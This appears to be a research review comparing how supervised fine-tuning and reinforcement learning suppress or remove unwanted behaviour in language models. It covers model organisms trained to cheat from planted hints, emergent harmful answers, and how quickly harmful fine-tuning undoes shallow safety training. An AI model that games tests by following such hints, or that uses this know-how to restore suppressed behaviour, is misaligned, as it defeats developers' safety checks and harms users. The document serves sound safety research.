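# Do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning suppress model behaviour in different ways, and how could we tell?

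## What suppression and removal mean, and how the two training methods work

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to stop doing things they do not want, such as giving dangerous advice or cheating on a test. They mostly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply example answers, and training makes the model more likely to give those answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Either method can make an unwanted behaviour rare. Researchers have not settled whether both methods change the behaviour inside the model in the same way, or whether one hides it while the other gradually removes it.

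He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, made a pair of models that shows the problem. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights (the numbers that training adjusts), to cheat on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a hint naming a wrong option, such as a line of fake grading code or a remark that an MIT researcher favours option E, the model switched to that option on 70.3% of the questions it could answer correctly without a hint. Researchers call a model like this, trained to have a known fault so that they can study it, a model organism.

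He and colleagues then trained the model twice to reduce the cheating, both times from the same starting point. SFT on 1,000 hinted questions with honest worked answers lowered the rate to 5.9%. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, lowered it to 6.6% when trained on the same questions. The test had 200 questions, and both models answered a little over half of them correctly without a hint, so the gap is less than one question.

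To test whether these two checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) differ, the researchers trained both on cheating again. After 2,000 examples, the SFT checkpoint cheated on 35.5% of questions and the GRPO checkpoint on 36.3%, a negligible difference. The original GPT-OSS-20B already followed the hints on 26.1% of questions before it was trained to cheat.

The result was different for a second behaviour, giving harmful answers to everyday questions. The same model did this 29.5% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. SFT reduced the rate to 3.83% and GRPO to 3.15%. After renewed training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 14.82% for the SFT checkpoint but only 6.28% for the GRPO checkpoint. (This GRPO run began with a short round of SFT, so it is not a pure test of RL.) For both behaviours, the SFT and GRPO checkpoints had similarly low rates before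 the renewed training, and nobody could have predicted from those rates which pair would differ afterwards.

### Suppression, removal and the range between them

Suppression means that a behaviour appears less often, whatever has happened inside the model. Removal means that the model has lost what it needs to produce the behaviour and would have to learn it again. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making a trained model lose particular knowledge, describes a level between the two. At this level, the knowledge remains in weakened form in the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity from which it computes its output, and takes more effort to recover than after suppression. Complete removal is probably best treated as the far end of a scale. *SoK* (2025), another survey, notes that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee and that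 many methods aim only at suppression.

Removing a behaviour also differs from removing knowledge. To cheat from a hint, a model has to read the hint and copy a letter, but it needs both skills for honest work, so nobody would want to remove them. Training could instead remove the learned link between seeing a hint and obeying it, which is much smaller than the knowledge of a language or a recipe for a toxin.

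We cannot distinguish these states from a low rate alone. A behaviour with a probability of one in ten thousand and one with a probability of one in a trillion will both usually give a count of zero in a thousand samples. The test prompts may also miss the situations in which the behaviour would appear. More samples and better prompts would not fully solve the problem, because two models can give practically the same outputs and still differ inside.

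In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages until almost no difference remained, so it behaved as if it had never learned Korean. Yet when they trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster than the oracle. As a control, they also trained a network with random starting weights to match the oracle, and it learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. The formerly bilingual model's head start therefore came from something left in its old weights. The same thing happened with multiplication and division.

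*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how this can happen. A model's earlier layers produce internal states, which the decoder, the last part of the network, turns into words. Training can suppress an output by changing the decoder while leaving the earlier layers nearly unchanged. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that outputs change long before internal states do, so timing may matter too.

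### The recovery curve

The renewed training in these experiments is called recovery training ("reactivation" or "relearning" in some papers). It follows suppression and tests whether the behaviour returns and how fast. A recovery curve plots the rate of the behaviour against the amount of recovery training. Two checkpoints that start at the same low rate can have very different curves.

A curve is hard to interpret without a second one from a model that never had the behaviour and receives the same training. If the suppressed model's curve climbs faster, some trace of the behaviour survived. In a comparison by He and colleagues for the insecure-code behaviour, the untouched GPT-OSS-20B went from 1.45% to 26.52% over the same 18,000 examples, well above both suppressed checkpoints. Suppression had apparently given them a resistance that the original model lacked. A slow curve can therefore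 mean either that the behaviour has gone or that it is still there but overridden by a stronger habit.

The curve also depends on what the recovery training contains, so a claim that a behaviour "comes back easily" is incomplete without specifying the training data. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edit to the weights had suppressed a memorised secret. One training step on the secret itself brought it back to a probability above 90%, while fifty steps of training that did not touch the secret left it below 0.3%. Cheating, however, increased even with unrelated training. When He and colleagues trained their suppressed checkpoints on 6,000 reasoning examples that had nothing to do with hints, the cheating rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% after SFT and from 6.6% to 12.4% after GRPO.

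### Suppressing a target and forgetting a bystander

When developers train a model on a new task, it often gets worse at old ones, which researchers call forgetting. Much of the research that compares SFT with RL studies forgetting rather than suppression. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports the gain on the trained task separately from the average drop in accuracy on other tasks. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) also measures forgetting as a drop in scores on unrelated benchmarks. Both papers report less forgetting after RL than after SFT.

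The finding that RL disturbs a model less comes from work on forgetting, and it may not apply to suppression. Forgetting affects abilities that no training example was aimed at, whereas suppression training acts on the behaviour itself. If the finding did apply, a behaviour that RL has suppressed should remain almost intact and return quickly. The insecure-code result fits that prediction badly, because the checkpoint with RL in its history recovered less.

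The two questions overlap in two safety tests that Chen and colleagues include among the tasks they did not train for. They count a lower score on those tests as forgetting, but it can equally be the return of harmful behaviour that earlier safety training had suppressed.

### How SFT and RL change a model

Training adjusts a model's weights so as to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Shenfeld and colleagues set the two losses side by side. For SFT it is

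$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

and for policy gradient, the family of RL methods that developers use on language models, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ for a complete answer. The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and answers, and its subscript shows where the answers come from: in SFT from $\pi_\beta$, which stands for whoever or whatever wrote the examples, and in RL from the model itself. $A(x,y)$ is the advantage, the score of an answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.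 It is positive for a better answer than usual and negative for a worse one. (In computing each update, the algorithm treats the sampled answers and their advantages as fixed.)

The formulas differ in who writes the answers and in whether an update can directly lower an answer's probability. SFT on honest answers never shows the model a cheating answer. Cheating becomes rarer only because probabilities add up to one, so raising the total probability of honest answers lowers that of all others. In RL, the model does cheat at first, the cheating answer gets a low score, and the update directly lowers its probability.

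Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, calculates each answer's advantage by sampling several answers to one prompt, subtracting the group's average score from each score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. He and colleagues sampled four answers at a time and gave +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one. If three of the four answers are planted, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the true answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each planted answer about −0.58. If all four are true, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the weights. The same happens if all four are planted, which is why some researchers begin with a short round of SFT. GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can change the probabilities (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

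On-policy data are answers sampled from the model at that point in training. Off-model data are answers that a different model or a person wrote. In the standard description of SFT, for example in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the target answers are fixed in advance and never come from the model. This is common practice, but the formula doesn't require it. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on correct answers from the starting model, and, in another variant, on fresh answers sampled at the start of each pass through the data. RL is often slightly off-policy, because large training systems save time by generating answers with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. Method and data can therefore be varied separately, which is necessary for testing which of them matters.

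Several of the arguments about SFT and RL rely on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution over answers differs from another. Here it compares the trained model with a reference distribution, such as the model before training or the source of the examples, and it can be calculated in two directions. Forward KL draws answers from the reference and averages the log of the ratio of the reference's probability to the trained model's. Reverse KL draws answers from the trained model and averages the log of the inverse ratio.

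The choice of KL direction makes a large difference for suppression. Suppose a model cheats 70% of the time before training and 1% afterwards. With the old model as reference, forward KL is about 2.6 and reverse KL about 1.1. If cheating falls further, to one in a million, forward KL rises to about 9.1, but reverse KL only rises to 1.2, because the trained model almost never produces the answers on which the two models disagree most. SFT amounts to minimising forward KL with the source of the examples as reference. RL often includes a penalty for reverse KL from the starting model, and with that penalty it amounts to minimising reverse KL from a version of the starting model that favours high-scoring answers. Many recent RL runs leave the penalty out, including the GRPO runs on the cheating behaviour.

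Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources either method needs. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that the network adds to them. He and colleagues used it for both SFT and GRPO on GPT-OSS-20B, with rank 32. The rank is the smaller dimension of the added matrices, and it limits how complicated a change they can make. Whatever the original weights could do is still in them, and the added matrices modify their output. If a study used LoRA for one method and trained all the weights for the other, we could not tell whether a difference in recovery came from the method or from the use of LoRA.

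### Who needs the answer, and three candidate explanations

People who test models for hidden capabilities have to decide how much training to try before they report that a model cannot do something. If behaviours suppressed by RL take several times more training to recover than those suppressed by SFT, a test with a fixed training budget may miss the RL-suppressed behaviours while finding the others. Developers who say they have trained a behaviour out also need it to stay absent after later training, which anyone can do with their own data once the model's weights are published.

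Researchers have offered three explanations of what determines whether training hides a behaviour or erodes it. The first is the training method, because imitation and reward change a network differently even when they use the same answers. The second is the training data, in which case SFT and RL differ only because SFT usually learns from other people's answers and RL from the model's own. The third is the training settings, chiefly the learning rate (the size of each update) and the length of training, in which case either method can hide or erode a behaviour.

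## The view that the training method decides

The case for this view depends on how SFT and RL updates treat answers that the model rarely gives. Their effect can be checked by hand in a model with only three possible answers.

### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a model answers a prompt badly with probability 0.90. It can also answer well in two ways, A with probability 0.08 and B with probability 0.02. For each answer $i$ the network computes a number $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

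$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training changes the logits. The gradient on a logit gives the direction and strength of the push from one update.

SFT on answer B raises $\log p_B$. The gradient on each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_B}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i=B] - p_i$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=B]$ is 1 for B and 0 for the other two. This gives −0.90 for the bad answer, −0.08 for A and +0.98 for B. The update pushes A down even though A is a good answer, because A is not in the training data.

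For RL, let a good answer earn a reward of 1 and a bad one 0. The expected reward is $J = p_A + p_B = 0.10$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $r_i - J$ is its advantage. The results are −0.09 for the bad answer, +0.072 for A and +0.018 for B. Both good answers rise, but each push is in proportion to how often the model already gives that answer.

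| | Bad | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, SFT on B | −0.90 | −0.08 | +0.98 |
| Gradient, expected policy gradient | −0.09 | +0.072 | +0.018 |
| End point, SFT on B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| End point, RL with a very weak KL penalty | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If SFT runs for long enough, B takes all the probability. In the textbook account, RL removes the bad answer and leaves A and B in their old ratio of four to one. Reverse KL from the starting model measures how far each method moves the model. It is ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), for RL and ln 50, or 3.91 nats, for SFT.

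The textbook account depends on the KL penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when rewards are only 0 or 1, every mixture of A and B earns the full reward, so the reward alone does not determine the mixture. Adding a very small penalty for KL from the starting model makes the solution unique. It is the starting model restricted to its good answers, which here gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2.

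Without the penalty, the ratio of A to B rises. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) proved in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that under plain policy gradient, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers changes at a rate equal to the difference between their gradients. In this example the difference is 0.054 in A's favour. Solving the equations from the starting probabilities gives a ratio of about 10 to 1 when the bad answer has fallen to 50%, and about 88 to 1 when it reaches 1%. The model is then about 2.4 nats from where it started, still much closer than after SFT on B.

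In a real network, the same penalty can work well on one task and badly on another. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports tests of several penalty strengths on a small Qwen model. On a task called PantryPlan, the strongest penalty kept the solutions about as varied as they were at the start, with no loss of correctness. On another task, MathIR, the model trained with that penalty solved only 21% of problems within eight tries, compared with 82% when trained with a method that replayed earlier good solutions.

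The zeros in the table are limits that no training run reaches. A softmax gives every answer some probability, so neither method removes the bad answer completely. For this reason, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) defines this kind of collapse as concentration of probability rather than literal loss of an answer.

### How the gap closes during training

SFT on any good answer pushes the bad answer's logit by $-p$, where $p$ is the bad answer's current probability. Policy gradient pushes it by $-p(1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.99, the pushes are −0.99 and −0.0099, so SFT's is a hundred times stronger. When $p$ is 0.01, they are −0.01 and −0.0099, so the two updates act almost identically on behaviour that is already rare.

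GRPO changes these sizes because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, with 0/1 rewards, that standard deviation sets the length of each prompt's update. For groups of eight, the average push on the bad logit is about −0.026 at probabilities of both 0.99 and 0.01. SFT is then 38 times stronger than GRPO at the start, while GRPO is 2.6 times stronger at the end, a difference that an ordinary change in learning rate could cancel.

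Some researchers attribute SFT's weaknesses to the large early push. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrote the SFT gradient as a policy gradient. In this form, only an exact copy of the demonstrated answer earns a reward, and that reward is multiplied by one over the answer's probability. For B, the multiplier is 50. They argued that such multipliers make training unstable, and cancelled them by multiplying the loss on each token (a word or part of a word) by the token's probability.

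With the same demonstrations, Wu and colleagues' change raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics tests by 15.66 points, compared with 2.09 for ordinary SFT. This is good evidence that the loss matters when the data stay fixed, at least for learning a skill. The explanation for the gain is less secure. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) objects that the multiplier cancels on average and that the gradient on the logits stays bounded. For example, a model that gives B 2% of the time and counts it 50 times over gets an ordinary push of 0.98. The change also brings SFT closer to RL in strength. In the three-answer model, it cuts the push on B from 0.98 to 0.0196, compared with 0.018 for policy gradient.

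Since the updates on the bad answer converge and the learning rate can offset differences in their size, a lasting difference between the methods has to come mostly from which answers, and which parts of answers, they train on. The three-answer model treats each answer as a single choice, but a real model writes one token at a time, with a new softmax at every step that depends on the text so far. SFT on B adjusts only the token choices along B, so it makes the first token of a bad answer less likely but never trains on what the model would write three sentences into a bad answer.

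RL trains on whatever the model writes, so at first it trains on a lot of bad text. In a batch of 64 prompts with eight answers each, about 460 of the 512 answers are bad if the bad-answer rate is 90%, compared with about five if the rate is 1%.

### When every sampled answer is bad

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all answers are bad. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, give the chance of this as $(1-s)^G$, where $s$ is the chance of a good answer and $G$ is the size of the group. With eight samples and a bad-answer rate of 0.90, 43% of groups are entirely bad. At 0.98, 85% are, the same share that *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports for the worst point of an actual run. At 0.999, 99.2% are, and training on a prompt with that rate has practically stopped.

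Developers can discard such groups and sample again until good and bad answers both appear, which is called dynamic sampling. Ellison and colleagues note that this takes many samples on prompts where the model almost never succeeds. It also leaves a second problem in place. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had already proved, in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, that the expected policy gradient for a prompt is small whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small, however poor the average reward. At a bad-answer rate of 0.999, the exact push on the bad logit is about −0.001, compared with −0.999 for SFT on a good answer.

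Razin and colleagues showed that, in a simplified linear model, the time RL needs grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while the time SFT needs grows no faster than $\ln(1/\sigma)$. At a bad-answer rate of 0.999, these expressions are about 1,000 and 3.5, ignoring constant factors. They also trained small image and text classifiers using the exact gradient, which ruled out unlucky sampling as an explanation. SFT quickly taught labels that the classifier almost never gave, but RL failed to teach them in any reasonable time.

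Razin and colleagues expected the problem to arise when developers try to reverse something a model already does, as suppression requires. A short round of SFT before RL largely solved it. On one question-answering dataset, SFT on 1% of the examples for 40% of the usual steps let RL reach 96% of the reward it got after a full round of SFT.

When RL is used to suppress a bad behaviour, the stall means that it trains least on the prompts where the behaviour is strongest. The behaviour may still fade on those prompts, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt and training on easier ones can carry over. But a developer who looks only at the average rate could miss a few prompts where nothing has changed. In experiments by He and colleagues, GRPO without prior SFT failed outright on a smaller model.

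### Two opposite predictions

Researchers have drawn two predictions about recovery from these mechanics, and they contradict each other.

The first prediction, which research on forgetting suggests, is that the behaviour should return easily after RL. The three-answer model seems to give a reason for this. RL moves it 2.30 nats and SFT 3.91, so RL should leave more of the old model intact, including whatever produced the bad answer.

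*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that seems to support this view. The paper treats a model as first choosing a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra, and then choosing an answer that follows from it. A strategy is valid for a prompt if it can lead to a correct answer. In the paper's idealised setting, RL with a vanishing KL penalty amplifies all strategies that are valid across the training prompts and keeps the starting model's preferences among them. SFT reinforces only the strategies that appear in the demonstrations. A and B in the three-answer model follow this pattern.

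Actual RL runs preserve less than the theorem suggests. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on mathematics. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the starting model's 16 answers to the same question, although a larger sample might have contained some of these strategies. The theorem also depends on the penalty. Cheng and colleagues note that without it, RL collapses onto the valid strategy that was most likely at the start.

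Even where the theorem holds, it protects only good strategies. In the three-answer model, giving up the bad answer adds 2.30 nats to the distance under either method, and the extra 1.61 nats for SFT comes entirely from choosing B over A. So RL's shorter distance reflects how it treats the good answers, and is no reason to think that more of the bad answer survives.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, reach a related result for a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. SFT on examples of the new behaviour alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero. RL that minimises reverse KL keeps the old behaviour, but only because the target includes it. When developers want to suppress the old behaviour, its share of the target is zero, so RL no longer preserves it.

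A strong KL penalty could leave the bad answer with some probability. With a penalty coefficient of 0.2, the best policy for the three-answer model still gives the bad answer 5.7% of the time. At 0.1 this drops to 0.04%, and at the 0.001 that Ellison and colleagues used it is effectively zero. To defend the first prediction for ordinary runs, its supporters would have to show that a smaller shift in output probabilities goes with a smaller change inside the network, which these derivations do not establish.

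Unlike SFT on good answers, RL trains on the model's own mistakes. The second prediction is therefore that RL will reach more of the bad behaviour, and that the behaviour will return slowly afterwards.

This prediction grew out of an argument about safety training by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They observed that models trained to refuse harmful requests nearly always begin their refusals with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Training can thus make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers.

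Qi and colleagues found that roughly this had happened. On harmful answers, the safety-trained models and their base versions differed sharply in the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the trained models completed it more than half the time. The suppression was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples changed the first few tokens most, and raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

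A behaviour should return faster if training has blocked it only at the start of a response than if training has blocked it at many points along the way. He et al. built on this idea, which they compared to an older result in imitation learning that a learner must practise in the situations its own errors lead to, not only in those an expert would meet. Their RL method, PEARL, cuts off old bad answers partway, lets the model continue from there and scores the continuation.

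But the argument does not favour ordinary RL over SFT. Qi and colleagues explain why both end up shallow. People writing SFT examples hardly ever write an answer that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In RL, the model soon learns to open with a refusal, so it almost never produces a harmful opening and isn't penalised for what would follow one. He and colleagues agree that ordinary RL produces too few of these half-finished bad answers, which is why PEARL adds them by hand. Qi and colleagues' remedy was to add SFT examples that begin harmfully and then turn back.

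The order of the data can also deepen suppression. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two versions of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both used the same loss, but only one followed a staged curriculum. With the curriculum, total suppression of unsafe tokens was about three times as large, and suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 2.7 times as large. This suggests that the choice of loss alone does not determine how deep suppression goes.

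### What SFT would do with the same samples

In the three-answer model, SFT can also train on the model's own good answers, freshly sampled at each step. A then makes up 80% of the examples and B 20%. The expected gradient is −0.90 for the bad answer, +0.72 for A and +0.18 for B, exactly ten times the policy gradient. The factor of ten appears because SFT here gets a full set of good examples, however rarely the model produces them. If SFT trains only on the good answers that turn up in an ordinary sample, the factor disappears and the two updates are equal on average. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) derives the general result that SFT on valid answers alone is a special case of REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm.

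RL's tendency to keep A and B in proportion therefore comes from the samples. Even a single large batch of good answers from the starting model would take SFT to 0.8 and 0.2, which is closer to the textbook end point than RL gets without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient also finds this nearest solution, under idealised assumptions. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that SFT with weighted examples fits the distribution obtained by multiplying the sampling probabilities by the weights, so suitable weights give SFT the same target as RL with a KL penalty.

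The stall also comes largely from the samples. If all eight answers are bad, SFT on the model's own good answers has nothing to copy. SFT can then learn only if a good answer comes from another source, and that answer would also give GRPO a contrast to learn from. The remaining difference is in weighting, since SFT trains at full strength on a rare good answer and plain policy gradient does not.

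Giving bad answers a negative score instead of zero makes no difference to the average update. The negative scores come from subtracting the same amount from every answer's reward, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* also notes. RL therefore does less inside a bad answer than the second prediction implies. At any point in an answer, the average push on the next token depends on how much that token changes the chance of a good ending, so it is zero if every continuation ends badly. RL can strengthen a recovery only where the model already sometimes recovers, and those recovered answers would be among the good ones that SFT copies.

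Some effects of the loss do not show up in averages, because training uses small groups and reuses its samples. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) compares GRPO with a version that learns only from correct answers. The penalties on wrong answers helped with some questions, but with others they kept the probability of correct answers from rising, or even lowered it. Another effect of the loss comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to prompts where success is rare than plain policy gradient does.

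Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested how much of RL's advantage over SFT remains when SFT uses the model's own samples. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 67.3% of a test set of artificial counting problems. After SFT on its own correct answers, sampled once, it solved 66.9%. GRPO on the same prompts raised accuracy to 77.8%, which was 10.9 percentage points higher than SFT. When Chaudhry resampled the SFT data from the improving model in three rounds, accuracy reached 70.1%, closing about 30% of that gap.

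The loss could explain the other 70%, but GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times, used a higher learning rate and drew more samples in total. SFT also kept all its correct answers, so easy problems dominated its data. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found almost no gap in a similar comparison where SFT trained on the current model's correct answers throughout. This version of SFT matched or beat PPO, a standard RL algorithm, and GRPO's remaining advantage came mainly from dropping prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong.

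Both experiments measured how well a model learns a skill, and neither included an attempt to bring back a suppressed behaviour. Chaudhry also did not run SFT with new samples at every step, which is the version that should match policy gradient on average.

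## The view that the training data decides

Most published comparisons of SFT with RL change both the loss and the source of the answers at once. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call such a comparison ill-defined unless it states where the SFT answers came from. On this view, the distinction between SFT and RL matters only because each usually comes with a particular kind of data.

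The best evidence for this comes from research on forgetting, where two groups independently traced RL's smaller losses to its data.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-weight robot-control model, to pick up a can in a simulator. SFT and RL used the same prompts. In RL, a correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, and the researchers kept only the correct ones.

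They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and old ones. The old tasks were six standard tests of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and coding for the language models, and opening and closing drawers for the robot. RL improved performance on the new task while barely changing the old scores. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial losses on the old ones, especially when the new task was mathematics. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off after SFT on chemistry.

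To find out what predicts these losses, the researchers built a much smaller experiment that they could run to completion hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The network answered the digit task by naming a digit, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much its recognition of clothing suffered.

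Forgetting rose with forward KL from the starting network, measured on the digit task, and SFT and RL runs lay on the same curve. That curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For the language models, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71. In the digit network, reverse KL did nearly as well as forward KL, at 0.93, but no measure of change in the weights or internal activity exceeded 0.58. The choice of SFT labels changed the trade-off but not the curve. One set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another used a mix of 0 and 4 for even digits and a mix of 1 and 5 for odd ones.

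Shenfeld and colleagues explain RL's shorter distance with a lemma and a theorem. The lemma concerns rejection sampling, or drawing answers from a model and throwing away the wrong ones. The distribution left after this filtering is the closest to the model in reverse KL of all distributions that contain only correct answers. In the three-answer model, this distribution was the mixture of 0.8 A and 0.2 B.

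The theorem treats policy gradient as repeated rounds of this filtering. Each round samples answers from the current model, filters them, and fits the model to what is left. Under strict conditions, the process ends at the closest fully correct distribution the model can represent. Rewards must be 0 or 1, each fit must be nearly complete, and the model's possible distributions must form a mathematically convenient family, which those of neural networks generally do not. Actual updates are small steps rather than complete fits, which is why RL without a penalty drifted away from the four-to-one ratio in the three-answer model.

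### Changing the answers and keeping the loss

A link between distance and forgetting does not show that the data are responsible, because RL's loss could also be what keeps the distance short. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task with four training objectives:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers from the model itself | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
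| Fixed answers from other models | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO trains on pairs of correct and wrong answers and widens the gap between their probabilities. 1–0 REINFORCE weights correct answers by 1 and wrong ones by 0, so it is the same as SFT on correct answers freshly sampled from the model itself. 1–0 REINFORCE retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. Other researchers had attributed RL's advantage to its penalties on wrong answers, but here the penalties made little difference, and retention depended heavily on where the answers came from.

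For the digit network, the researchers could calculate ideal labels. For each picture, these were the starting network's own probabilities restricted to the correct digits, the equivalent of 0.8 A and 0.2 B. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than RL, although SFT on arbitrary labels had caused more. The researchers also used SFT, without any RL, to train a new network on the outputs of an RL-trained network. The new network matched the RL-trained one on both tasks to within noise.

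These results are unusually clean, but a digit label is a single choice among ten, whereas a language model's answer can run to hundreds of tokens, and nobody can write down the ideal distribution over such answers. The test with four objectives did use a language model, but only on one task. Its fixed answers were both out of date and written by other models, so the test cannot show which of the two caused the harm.

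### The model's own answers, old and fresh

Chen and colleagues separated the two by training Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights in three ways: SFT on answers from the larger Llama-3.3-70B, "Self-SFT" on correct answers sampled once from the starting model, and GRPO. Each training run used one of three tasks: IFEval, which tests instruction following; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge; and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

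With Llama-3.1-8B, SFT on MMLU raised the score on that test by 11.1 percentage points but lowered scores on the others by an average of 38.5, while GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the others. On Countdown, SFT gained 25.5 points and lost 36.4 elsewhere, while GRPO gained 60.4 and lost nothing. SFT gained more than GRPO on IFEval (25.2 points against 18.4), but it also lost more elsewhere (27.8 against 3.4).

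Self-SFT did worse than GRPO on the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, so training on answers the model wrote itself was not enough to match GRPO. The table gives the average loss on other tasks in percentage points, with forward KL from the starting model in brackets.

| Task trained on | Self-SFT | SFT on the larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
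| MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |

This is puzzling given the lemma. Correct answers sampled from the starting model come from the filtered distribution that lies nearest to it, so SFT on them should keep the model close to its starting point, as SFT on ideal labels did in the digit network. Yet Self-SFT on MMLU moved the model nearly ten times as far as GRPO did. A likely reason is that the lemma describes the whole distribution, while training used at most five samples per prompt, each seen twice. A model can lower its loss on five long answers by memorising their wording, which moves it away from the distribution they came from. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that the learning rate matters too.

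Chen and colleagues found that sampling fresh answers for each pass through the data largely solved the problem. On IFEval and MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way with the ordinary SFT loss matched or beat the target-task accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with mild or no forgetting. SFT on answers recorded during a GRPO run produced slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

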